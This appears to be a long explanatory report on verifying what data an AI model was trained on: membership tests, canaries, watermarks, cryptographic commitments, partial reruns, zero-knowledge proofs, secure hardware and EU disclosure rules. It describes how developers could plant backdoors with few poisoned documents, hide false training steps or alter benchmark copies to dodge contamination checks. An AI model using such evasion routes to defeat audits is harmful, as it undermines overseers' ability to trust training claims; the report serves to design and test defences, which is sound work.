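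The argument is convincing for a secret commercial model, but "cannot" is too strong if someone can train a suitable reference model. Banaei and colleagues tried using a second official version of OLMo 2 as the reference, trained on the same data as the first in a different order. It worked almost as well as the exact counterpart, with an AUROC of 0.745 compared with 0.767. Such a reference also deals with the Harry Potter problem, since the fan pages would be in both models' training data. The obstacles are therefore secrecy and cost, and a cooperative developer could remove at least the secrecy. A regulator deciding which company to inspect can accept weaker evidence than a court.

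### Planting random markers

Zhang and colleagues propose ways to get a sound false positive rate without retraining. One is to plant a random string, called a canary, in a text before publishing it. The recruiter's publisher could generate a long random code, hide it in the web page where only crawlers would read it, and keep a record of it. To test a model later, the publisher would compare the model's loss on the hidden code with its loss on 999 other codes generated the same way.

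If the developer never trained on the page, the model cannot depend on which code the publisher happened to draw. The real code is then equally likely to have any rank, and the chance that it lands among the k lowest losses out of N is at most

k / N

If it ranks in the lowest 10 of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the developer's data and training method were.

The publisher has to plant the code in advance, so this method does not work for text that is already online. A developer's filters may also delete hidden text, and a model may not memorize a code that appeared only once in its training data. Failing to find the code is therefore only weak evidence that the model was not trained on the page. Finding it does not show where the developer got the page, since someone else may have copied the page along with the code.

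Another option is a watermark. The creator generates text with a program that slightly favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list, then checks whether the suspect model favours them too. Zhang and colleagues cite researchers who detected this preference when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

Their remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Such a match can be persuasive in court, but few texts are memorised that well. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the training texts that their membership test had identified most confidently. The easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract.

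### Completing text that was not in the training data

A model's ability to reproduce a passage is also weaker evidence than it seems that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 150,000 passages this way. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

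The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers also deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%.

They found no sign that the models had invented the passages creatively. The data still contained near-copies, and some passages continued an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Boilerplate is a similar problem. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many of the documents that an OLMo 2 model could continue exactly were software licences and other standard text.

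Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for example by replacing half of the tokens with random ones or switching letters between upper and lower case. After brief training on the copies, even a model with 500 million weights could complete one of the originals exactly. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train on a benchmark's questions and truthfully report that the data contained no matching sequences.

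### What it means for a text to be "in" the training data

These results make it unclear what a membership test should detect. Researchers usually count a text as present if enough of its short word sequences appear in the data, but they disagree about how many are enough. In their benchmark, Duan and colleagues counted a text as unused if up to 80% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, while Shi and colleagues set the limit at 20%. A text with 50% overlap would therefore count as unused under Duan's limit but not under Shi's.

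The tests do not follow either definition closely. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones, which would let an accused company challenge an auditor's evidence. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that a model had trained on, the tests often classified the altered texts as unused, sometimes more confidently than texts that really were unused.

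An evaluator should therefore decide which question a test should answer before running it. An evaluator who wants to know whether the developer copied the recruiter's article without permission needs to find out whether that article was in the collection, but for judging whether a test score is inflated, it matters more whether the model learned the answers from any source. Comparing texts cannot always establish whether the developer copied the article, because an altered copy may share no long sequence with the original, but a record of how the developer made the copy could.

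### What open models make possible

When developers publish a model's full training data, an evaluator can search it instead of inferring what it contains. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, which builds a sorted index of the training text and can quickly count how often a sequence of any length occurs. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses this kind of index to show users which passages in a model's answers also appear word for word in the training data.

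Such a match shows that the words were available to the model, but it doesn't show that they caused the answer. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, and the index misses paraphrases because it finds only exact matches. If an answer contains a false statement about older workers, an evaluator could still use the matches to see which websites made the same claim.

Open models also let researchers check the inference methods. Because the developers of Pythia and OLMo publish intermediate versions and the order of the training data, Wang and colleagues could take an intermediate version and compare the texts it had just trained on with texts used later in training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them yet. Good results on such models don't show how well a method works on a commercial model whose data and training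 are secret.

### Checking whether a disclosed list is complete

Suppose the hiring company tells an auditor that its training data came from forty named employers. With access to the model's probabilities and some comparable applications from each employer that were not used in training, the auditor could use dataset inference to check that the company trained on data from all forty. But this method cannot rule out the omissions that Shen and colleagues warn about.

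A negative result is weak evidence that the company did not use a document. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the company used a particular document, and the test has the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured. If the test does not flag the document, the probability falls only to 49%. A test of 13 well-matched pairs is far more informative, but it would still miss one in five of the collections the company used, and it covers only the collection tested. To catch the company leaving a forty-first employer off the list, the auditor would already have to suspect that employer and have some of its applications to test.

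## Proving which data a model was trained on

An auditor would not have to guess what a company had left off its list of training data if the company could prove that the list was complete. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure for doing this a proof of training data. In their definition, a developer gives an auditor the finished weights, the dataset D that it says it used, and supporting evidence, such as copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then runs a check that has to meet two conditions:

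- If D is the real dataset and the evidence is honest, the auditor accepts with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁.
- If D differs from the real dataset, the auditor rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, whatever false evidence the developer can feasibly compute.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ have to be far below one half.

The second condition is very demanding, because changing even one record in a million makes a different dataset. Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet it. An auditor could come close by retraining the whole model, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Any check that uses much less computing power will almost certainly miss a difference of a few records.

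Developers and auditors can instead use signed records, partial reruns of training, zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware, all of which rely on cryptographic fingerprints.

### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree combines many fingerprints into one. Suppose the hiring company had only four old applications, A, B, C and D. It would build the tree like this:

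1. Hash each application to get a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together to get the root, and publish it.

If the company later changed a word in any application, the root would no longer match. The company can also prove that C was in the collection without revealing the other applications. It gives the auditor C, d and ab. The auditor hashes C, combines that fingerprint with d to get cd, combines cd with ab, and compares the result with the published root. For 200,000 applications, the auditor would need at most 18 fingerprints besides the application itself, because each level of the tree has half as many entries as the one below.

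The published root is a commitment because the company can no longer change the data unnoticed. A good commitment also hides the data, but a plain hash does not hide data that is easy to guess. If a record contained only the word "hired" or "rejected", anyone could hash both words and see which hash matched. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each record before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it reveals the record.

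The company could still publish the fingerprint of 200,000 unobjectionable applications and train the model on different ones. The hard part is linking the fingerprint to the finished weights.

### Signed pipeline records

The cheapest link is a signed statement. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using two tools that programmers already use for ordinary software. In-toto is a standard format for statements about how somebody produced a file, and Sigstore is a service for signing them. For a model, the process would work as follows:

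1. During training, the developer's software records the versions or fingerprints of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the code, the settings, the random seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times.
2. When training ends, the software hashes the finished weights and puts their fingerprint in the same in-toto statement.
3. The developer signs the statement through Sigstore.
4. A customer or auditor hashes the weights they received, checks that the fingerprint matches the one in the statement, and verifies the signature.

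Hashing and signing take very little compute compared with training. Tan and colleagues propose that companies run these checks automatically before using anyone else's model, then admit the model, block it or set it aside for a person to examine. They have not yet measured how much delay the checks would add or how many harmless models they would stop.

The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. This protects a customer from a stranger who swaps the model for another on a download site. It offers much less protection from a dishonest developer, who can sign a false list of datasets as easily as a true one. Signing does make a false list harder to disown later, which may discourage some developers from lying. The platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues propose would do the signing instead of the developer, but then everyone has to trust whoever operates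 the platform.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the order of the data and all the settings. The auditor loads one saved copy, trains it on the data that the developer's record lists next, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Suppose the developer falsified k training steps and the auditor checks each step with probability p. If a check always exposes a false step, the chance of catching the developer is

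1 − (1 − p)^k

If an auditor has a 1% chance of checking each training step, it has a 1% chance of catching a single false step, about a 10% chance of catching at least one of 10, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. The developer has to commit to its records before anyone picks the steps to check. Otherwise, it could record those steps honestly and falsify others.

Poisoning may require very few false steps. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. The model in Choi and colleagues' main experiment trained on 491,520 tokens per step, so all 250 documents would fit in one step. A check of 1% of steps would miss that step 99 times out of 100. However, a model might not learn a backdoor from a single step. If the developer instead put one poisoned document into each of 250 steps, the same check would catch at least one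 of them 92% of the time.

#### Cheap tests to decide where to look

Choi and colleagues reduce the cost by rerunning only the suspicious parts. To find them, they use the fact that a model briefly remembers data it has just trained on. For each record they calculate

memorization = average loss on unused records − loss on this record

This figure jumps when the model trains on the record, then gradually falls. If the developer claims to have used a record at a certain point and there is no jump, the auditor has reason to rerun that part of the training. Testing 1% of the records this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training.

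They tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and simulated several kinds of cheating. It detected when a developer had joined saved copies of the model from two different training runs, or had made up intermediate copies. It also detected when the developer had skipped data they claimed to use, even when this was only 5% of the data in one part of the run.

Data that the developer used but did not declare is much harder to detect, because an auditor can't test whether a model has memorized records the auditor doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code equal to 5% of one training segment's data, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had changed more than normal during that segment, and rerunning it confirmed the discrepancy. A developer who added a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape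 detection. Choi and colleagues therefore list copyright violations and backdoors among the problems their method cannot yet detect. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its training data during training.

A cleverer developer might look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. It could choose convenient starting weights, or construct data that pushes the weights in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues' defence is to calculate the random seed for the whole run from the data:

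s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_n), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to d_n are the training records, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one record changes both unpredictably, so the developer cannot adjust the data to suit a training path it has already planned. This should also make it much harder to tamper with the random starting numbers, as the dishonest company does in the attack that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

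#### Why honest reruns do not match exactly

Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps. If the auditor tolerates these discrepancies, a dishonest developer can try to hide a change of the same size.

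*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the discrepancies between hardware. The developer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and round after every operation. The developer also logs which way it rounded values that were close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. This gave exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long. For the language model, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step.

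Exact matches make disputes easy to settle. The auditor retrains the model, builds a Merkle tree from the fingerprints of all the saved copies, and compares its root with the developer's. If the roots differ, the two compare the next level down, follow the branch that differs, and continue until they reach the first copy on which they disagree. With 1,024 copies, this takes ten comparisons. A judge then needs to rerun only the short stretch of training between the last matching copy and that one to decide who is right. However, the auditor still has to retrain the entire model and see all the data.

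In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) accept that reruns of the same training differ, and measure how much honest runs differ. In their setting, an organisation pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model on the organisation's data. Before the work begins, someone runs the same training on several kinds of chip and compares the gradients, the calculated directions for adjusting the weights. The provider then trains the model and commits to its records. A committee reruns randomly chosen segments and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than honest runs do.

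This check caught every attack Su and colleagues tested, including one designed with knowledge of the rules to stay within the limits. The same attack got past Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting. The check added 14.3% to the total computation, not counting the preparatory runs. The committee would occasionally reject honest work. When Su and colleagues reused a limit with different data, settings and chips, the rate of false rejections averaged 0.055% and reached 1.1% at worst. At the worst rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 20 segments about one time in five.

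The method suits a customer checking a contractor better than an auditor checking a developer, because the customer supplies the data and nobody has to prove what it contains. It depends on the committee having an honest majority and on someone measuring the honest differences fairly. It does not keep the data private from the committee.

### Recording every step with Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the checks into the training run itself, so that the auditor doesn't have to rerun anything. The developer installs their recording program on the computers that train the model. At each step, the program does the following:

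1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data, and the optimizer state, which is a set of running totals that influence the size of each adjustment.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It uses the records to generate an unpredictable number, which gives the step a 1% chance of selection. If it selects the step, it reruns it with the declared training code and compares the results.
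4. It signs the record and links it to the previous one with a hash, so that nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed.

Afterwards, the auditor checks the chain of records and confirms that the finished weights match a fingerprint in it. The auditor can also check whether a passage, such as a benchmark question, was in the data. This check finds only exact matches, so it would miss reworded questions.

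Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply the weights by a fixed random matrix and hash the much smaller set of numbers that results. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With it, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this on two graphics chips over 100 million tokens, a short run given that Choi and colleagues' much smaller model trained on 8.8 billion. The overhead in a long run on thousands of chips is therefore unknown.

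The researchers secretly added, removed or replaced training data, and detection rates were close to the theory's predictions. At the amounts that earlier researchers had needed for poisoning, detection was almost certain. But these experiments spread the false data evenly over the training run, and the formula above shows how much easier it would be to hide a few false steps.

The weakest point is the recording program, which runs on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and have it check itself for changes, and they assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. They describe part of this protection as "best-effort". A developer that broke the protection could sign any records it liked. They also describe a version that uses a cryptographic proof instead of the disguise, but they chose the disguise because it is faster.

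Their mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests. When the program reruns a step, it compares the compressed fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random. A developer might be able to design a change that leaves the fingerprint and the optimizer state the same, so that only the randomly chosen weight could reveal it. If the change affected one weight in a thousand, the chance of catching a false step would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 such steps would fall from 95% to 0.3%.

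Liu and Sharma, who had full knowledge of the matrix, tried to find such changes in a model with 100 million weights. They could not meaningfully alter the model's behaviour without changing the fingerprint or badly damaging the model. This is encouraging, but a better method might succeed.

A developer could also hide undeclared examples in the training code, where the record of the data would not include them. The recording program therefore saves a sealed copy of the code and measures its size, because code containing a large dataset would be suspiciously long. A few hundred short examples would be much harder to notice.

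### Zero-knowledge proofs

Reruns require someone to see the data or to trust a program that reads it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it carried out a calculation correctly on hidden data, without revealing anything about the data except the result.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The developer rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and then has to show that the values satisfy the equations. Checking the equations one by one would take too long and reveal the data, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and tests these at random points.

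A few random tests are enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is 1,000 and the auditor picks at random from 2⁶⁴ points, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of passing a test. Unlike a partial rerun, the proof covers every step, so a single false step would almost certainly make the proof fail.

#### What an auditor could ask

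Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit, which first proves how the developer trained the model and then answers questions about the data:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the records.
3. The developer proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
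4. An auditor sends a question in the form of a function F(data, weights). The developer calculates the answer and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

One trial tested whether any of the 1,020 photographs used to train a flower classifier closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At that price, auditing 260 million documents would cost $26 million, although text might be cheaper or more expensive to check. An auditor could also ask the hiring company how many of its 200,000 applications came from people over 55, and get a proven answer without reading any of them.

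Proofs can also enforce rules about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the developer commits to a data policy before training. The policy might forbid certain records or limit how many come from one source. A developer that breaks the policy or skips a training step cannot produce a valid proof. For the hiring model, such a policy could cap the share of applications from any one employer.

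The developer still has to reveal some things. ZkAudit discloses the model's architecture but not its weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, because the public program for checking the proof contains it. Many companies treat that procedure as a trade secret.

#### What the proofs cost

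Zero-knowledge proofs are quick to check (about a hundredth of a second each for ZkAudit) but extremely slow to produce, as the table shows. The time for Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the time for VeriLoRA comes from Xia and colleagues. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

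| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Small image network | About 15 minutes |
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | Small image network | 48–328 seconds, depending on precision |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | Language models with 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
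| zkLLMPoT | The score on a 512-token test | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Kaizen took 22 minutes per step to train a network with 10 million weights on 16 images at each step, compared with 6 seconds for training and auditing with the rerun method of Srivastava and colleagues, according to their paper.

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps. Proving a 3,000-step fine-tuning run that normally takes 6–12 minutes would take 4–9 days. A company might accept that for a hiring model it updates once a year. Pretraining a large language model takes far more computation, so a thousandfold increase would be infeasible.

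Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the proof takes so much computing power and memory. It has to account for every intermediate value, which required 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights. The software fits this onto a chip with 80 gigabytes only by handling one layer at a time. AI chips are also designed for fast, approximate arithmetic with short numbers, while many of these proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers up to 256 bits long.

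The proofs also restrict how the developer trains the model. ZkAudit uses numbers with a fixed count of digits, because proofs about ordinary computer arithmetic would be even slower. This lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by 0.5–0.7 percentage points.

#### Proving a test result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the cost by not proving the training at all. Their system, zkLLMPoT, appeared in October 2026 and works as follows:

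1. The auditor and the developer agree on the model's architecture and on how to score it.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves that the score is correct.

The time needed to produce a proof does not depend on how long the developer trained the model. Proofs for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights took 41–59 seconds, and checking a proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights the developer has rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the model customers use.

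An oblivious audit hides the auditor's questions from the developer, while zkLLMPoT hides the developer's weights from the auditor. The score could measure bias, for example as the difference between the model's average loss on texts from two groups.

zkLLMPoT does not show which data the developer used, even though its name refers to a proof of training. Two companies with identical weights could produce the same valid proof even if one of them had trained on stolen applications. The proof also does not rule out contamination, because the developer may have trained on public test questions before committing to the weights. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could look for memorized texts by asking for a proof of the model's loss on a particular text. This would guarantee that the loss figure is correct, but a low loss would be no stronger evidence that the model was trained on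 the text than in any other membership test.

### Secure hardware

Some server processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The processor can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran and on what data. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature without seeing the data or rerunning the training.

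Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system for language models with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI. If the hiring company used it, the process would look like this:

1. The company loads the training program into the protected area, and the processor takes a fingerprint of it.
2. The NVIDIA chip provides a signed statement that it is genuine and correctly configured.
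3. The program reads the applications, hashes them and trains the model.
4. The program hashes the finished weights, and the processor signs a statement that contains all the fingerprints.
5. The auditor verifies the signatures and checks that the fingerprints match the approved program and the committed applications.

A large training dataset does not fit in the protected memory, so it has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the company could change a record at any time, even between two readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program uses it. Training programs usually read records in random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash that gives the same result in any order.

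Chantasantitam and colleagues' system added less than 11% to the time for common operations, far less than zero-knowledge proofs add. They aimed for little slowdown compared with ordinary work in the same protected environment, so the figure probably leaves out any slowdown from the protection itself. They also used a formal verification tool to check that their protocol is secure against the attacks they considered.

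Those attacks exclude two important kinds, physical tampering and side-channel attacks. Physical tampering includes connecting a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, or swapping one chip for another. Side-channel attacks work out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. Chantasantitam and colleagues acknowledge that side channels are common and that attackers can use them to obtain secret keys. Su and colleagues cite recent research that found further weaknesses when AI programs run on protected hardware.

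Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements that look genuine. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a key stolen from a single chip is enough to destroy the guarantee. The risk is greater in an audit, because the developer may own the machines and have months alone with them. An auditor could reduce this risk by requiring that training take place in a data centre that neither the developer nor its business partners control. Secure hardware might also be a safer place to run the recording program that Liu and Sharma use.

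### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that the hiring company trained its model on exactly the 200,000 applications it committed to would still be valid if an employee had changed some of the recruiters' decisions the day before the company hashed the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A proof can show that the report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining.

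The company could extend the protection further back by having each employer sign its records when it makes a decision. Nobody could then change a record without the employer's key, but an employer could still sign a false record.

Proofs also can't establish that the data is representative. ZkAudit could prove that 5% of the applications list an age over 55. The auditor would still need another source to check whether the ages are correct and to estimate what share of next year's applicants will be over 55.

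A proof also cannot reveal whether the data was already poisoned when the developer hashed it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data, and Tan and colleagues say that checking file integrity cannot rule out backdoors. A commitment can still help after someone discovers a backdoor, because investigators can search the committed data for the trigger and know that the developer has not deleted anything since hashing it.

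Most companies that build specialised tools start from someone else's model. A proof of fine-tuning covers the company's own training data but not what the original model learned. Liu and Sharma give the auditor a copy of the starting weights and assume that an inspection would find any large amount of undeclared information in them. As with audits in general, the underlying model would need its own proof, which would have to cover all of pretraining.

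## What laws and standards require developers to disclose

The main laws on training data require developers to provide written descriptions instead of technical proofs. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language models that many of those tools build on. California has a separate law on generative AI.

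| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | Who can check it | Data conditions it helps with | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 and related articles | Documentation showing that the data is good enough | Regulators, and partly customers | Mainly national authorities | Reliable sources, enough data | December 2027 for hiring tools |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the training content | Anyone | The EU's AI Office | Mainly reliable sources | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
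| California's AB 2013 | A "high-level summary" of the training datasets | Anyone | No named agency | Mainly reliable sources | January 2026 |

### The EU's data rules for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the hiring model would fall under Article 10. The article's central requirement, quoted in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, is that the data for training, validating and testing the system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The developer must also manage the data properly, which includes attention to design choices, data collection, preparation and bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*.

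Under Article 10, the hiring company's data has to suit the setting in which employers will use the tool, including its geography. Even 200,000 applications to German employers might not be good enough for a tool that the company sells in Portugal. The article also applies to the company's own test data, so including only thirty Black women could be a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

The article's wording is flexible and sets no numerical thresholds, so auditors have no clear line between a pass and a fail. For example, they can't tell from it whether it is enough for 5% of applicants in the data to be over 55, or how many wrong labels are too many. However, a strict ban on errors would be impossible to meet, because researchers have found many errors even in carefully built benchmarks.

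The company has to write technical documentation that lets regulators judge whether it complies. Customers receive some information about the datasets, but the documentation is not public. For most high-risk products, an approved outside body may have to assess the system before sale. But according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the only standalone high-risk uses that currently involve such bodies are biometric ones, such as recognising people's faces. The company would therefore assess its own hiring tool, and a national authority could check its work later.

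National authorities can demand the datasets as well as the documents. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask these authorities for documentation, and the authorities can then require it from the company. Journalists and independent researchers have no such right under this rule. Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows companies to use certified outside firms to verify their data management and the integrity of their datasets. This optional verification comes closest to an independent check for tampering. Protection against attacks falls mainly under a separate article on cybersecurity.

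The hiring company would also need facts about the language model it started from. The Act requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The agreement could give an auditor of the hiring model some indirect knowledge of the underlying model's data.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A company needs to know people's race to compare selection rates by race. European privacy law restricts the use of such "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion and health but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who need the data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them.

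A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with strong privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
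- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data.

The fourth condition is a problem for outside evaluation. On a plain reading, the hiring company could use applicants' race to measure its own selection rates but could not show an outside auditor the individual records. It isn't clear whether an auditor working on the company's behalf counts as another party. The company could run the auditor's program and return only the totals, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated them correctly.

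### A later start date

Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved this to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the amendment are delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Article 4a already applies, so companies may collect sensitive data to look for bias before they have to show that their data is representative.

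The rules cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its developer later makes significant changes to the design. If the hiring company sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design without meeting Article 10. A system intended for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same.

### Public summaries of general-purpose models

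Article 53(1)(d) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained the model on. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published a six-page template in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe its three sections:

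1. General information asks who the developer is, which model the summary covers, and what types of data the developer used, such as text or images.
2. Data sources covers public datasets, private datasets, pages collected from the web, data from users, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Data processing asks how the developer respected copyright holders' objections to text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

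The section on synthetic data includes questions about the models that generated it, and the answers could help an evaluator decide which inherited faults to test for. The summary contains little information about whether the data is representative, and nothing in the template would let a reader rule out tampering.

*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, criticises the template for requiring only broad ranges for dataset size and very little information about licensed data. Open Future had proposed precise figures. It does welcome the template's scope, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training.

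The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. They showed that the Office expected developers to have their documentation ready. Developers of models that pose systemic risks received additional questions. The firm describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

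The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may be more useful for finding omissions than the requests are, because an employee who prepared an undisclosed dataset can report it.

### How the first summaries scored

Blankvoort and colleagues developed a system to score the summaries for transparency and usefulness. They broke the template down into 242 items, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. Each item tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards the usefulness score.

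A reader gives each item 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient. More important items have more weight. If a list of sources had a weight of 3 and a contact address a weight of 1, a summary with only the address would get 25% for those two items. The calculation excludes items that don't apply to a model.

In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four in a wider search. They also scored a document Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but did not claim to be a summary under the Act.

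| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Bielik lost marks because its summary referred readers to other papers for details of its public datasets. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft stated in its document that it follows the law on personal information.

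A high score doesn't mean that a summary is true or very useful to an evaluator. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the developers' text without comparing it with the training data, so a clear and complete but false summary could get an A. The template also asks for much less about some kinds of data than others. Bria AI, which reports using only licensed data, had relatively few questions to answer and scored well by answering them. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, and they chose the weights themselves.

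More importantly, the largest developers had published nothing, although several had released new models since the duty began. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a Euractiv report that Google and OpenAI were still working out what the rules required. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes what big developers have said about their data elsewhere. Mistral's documentation for one model mentions public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and users' conversations, and Google's lists similar categories, but neither passage names a dataset.

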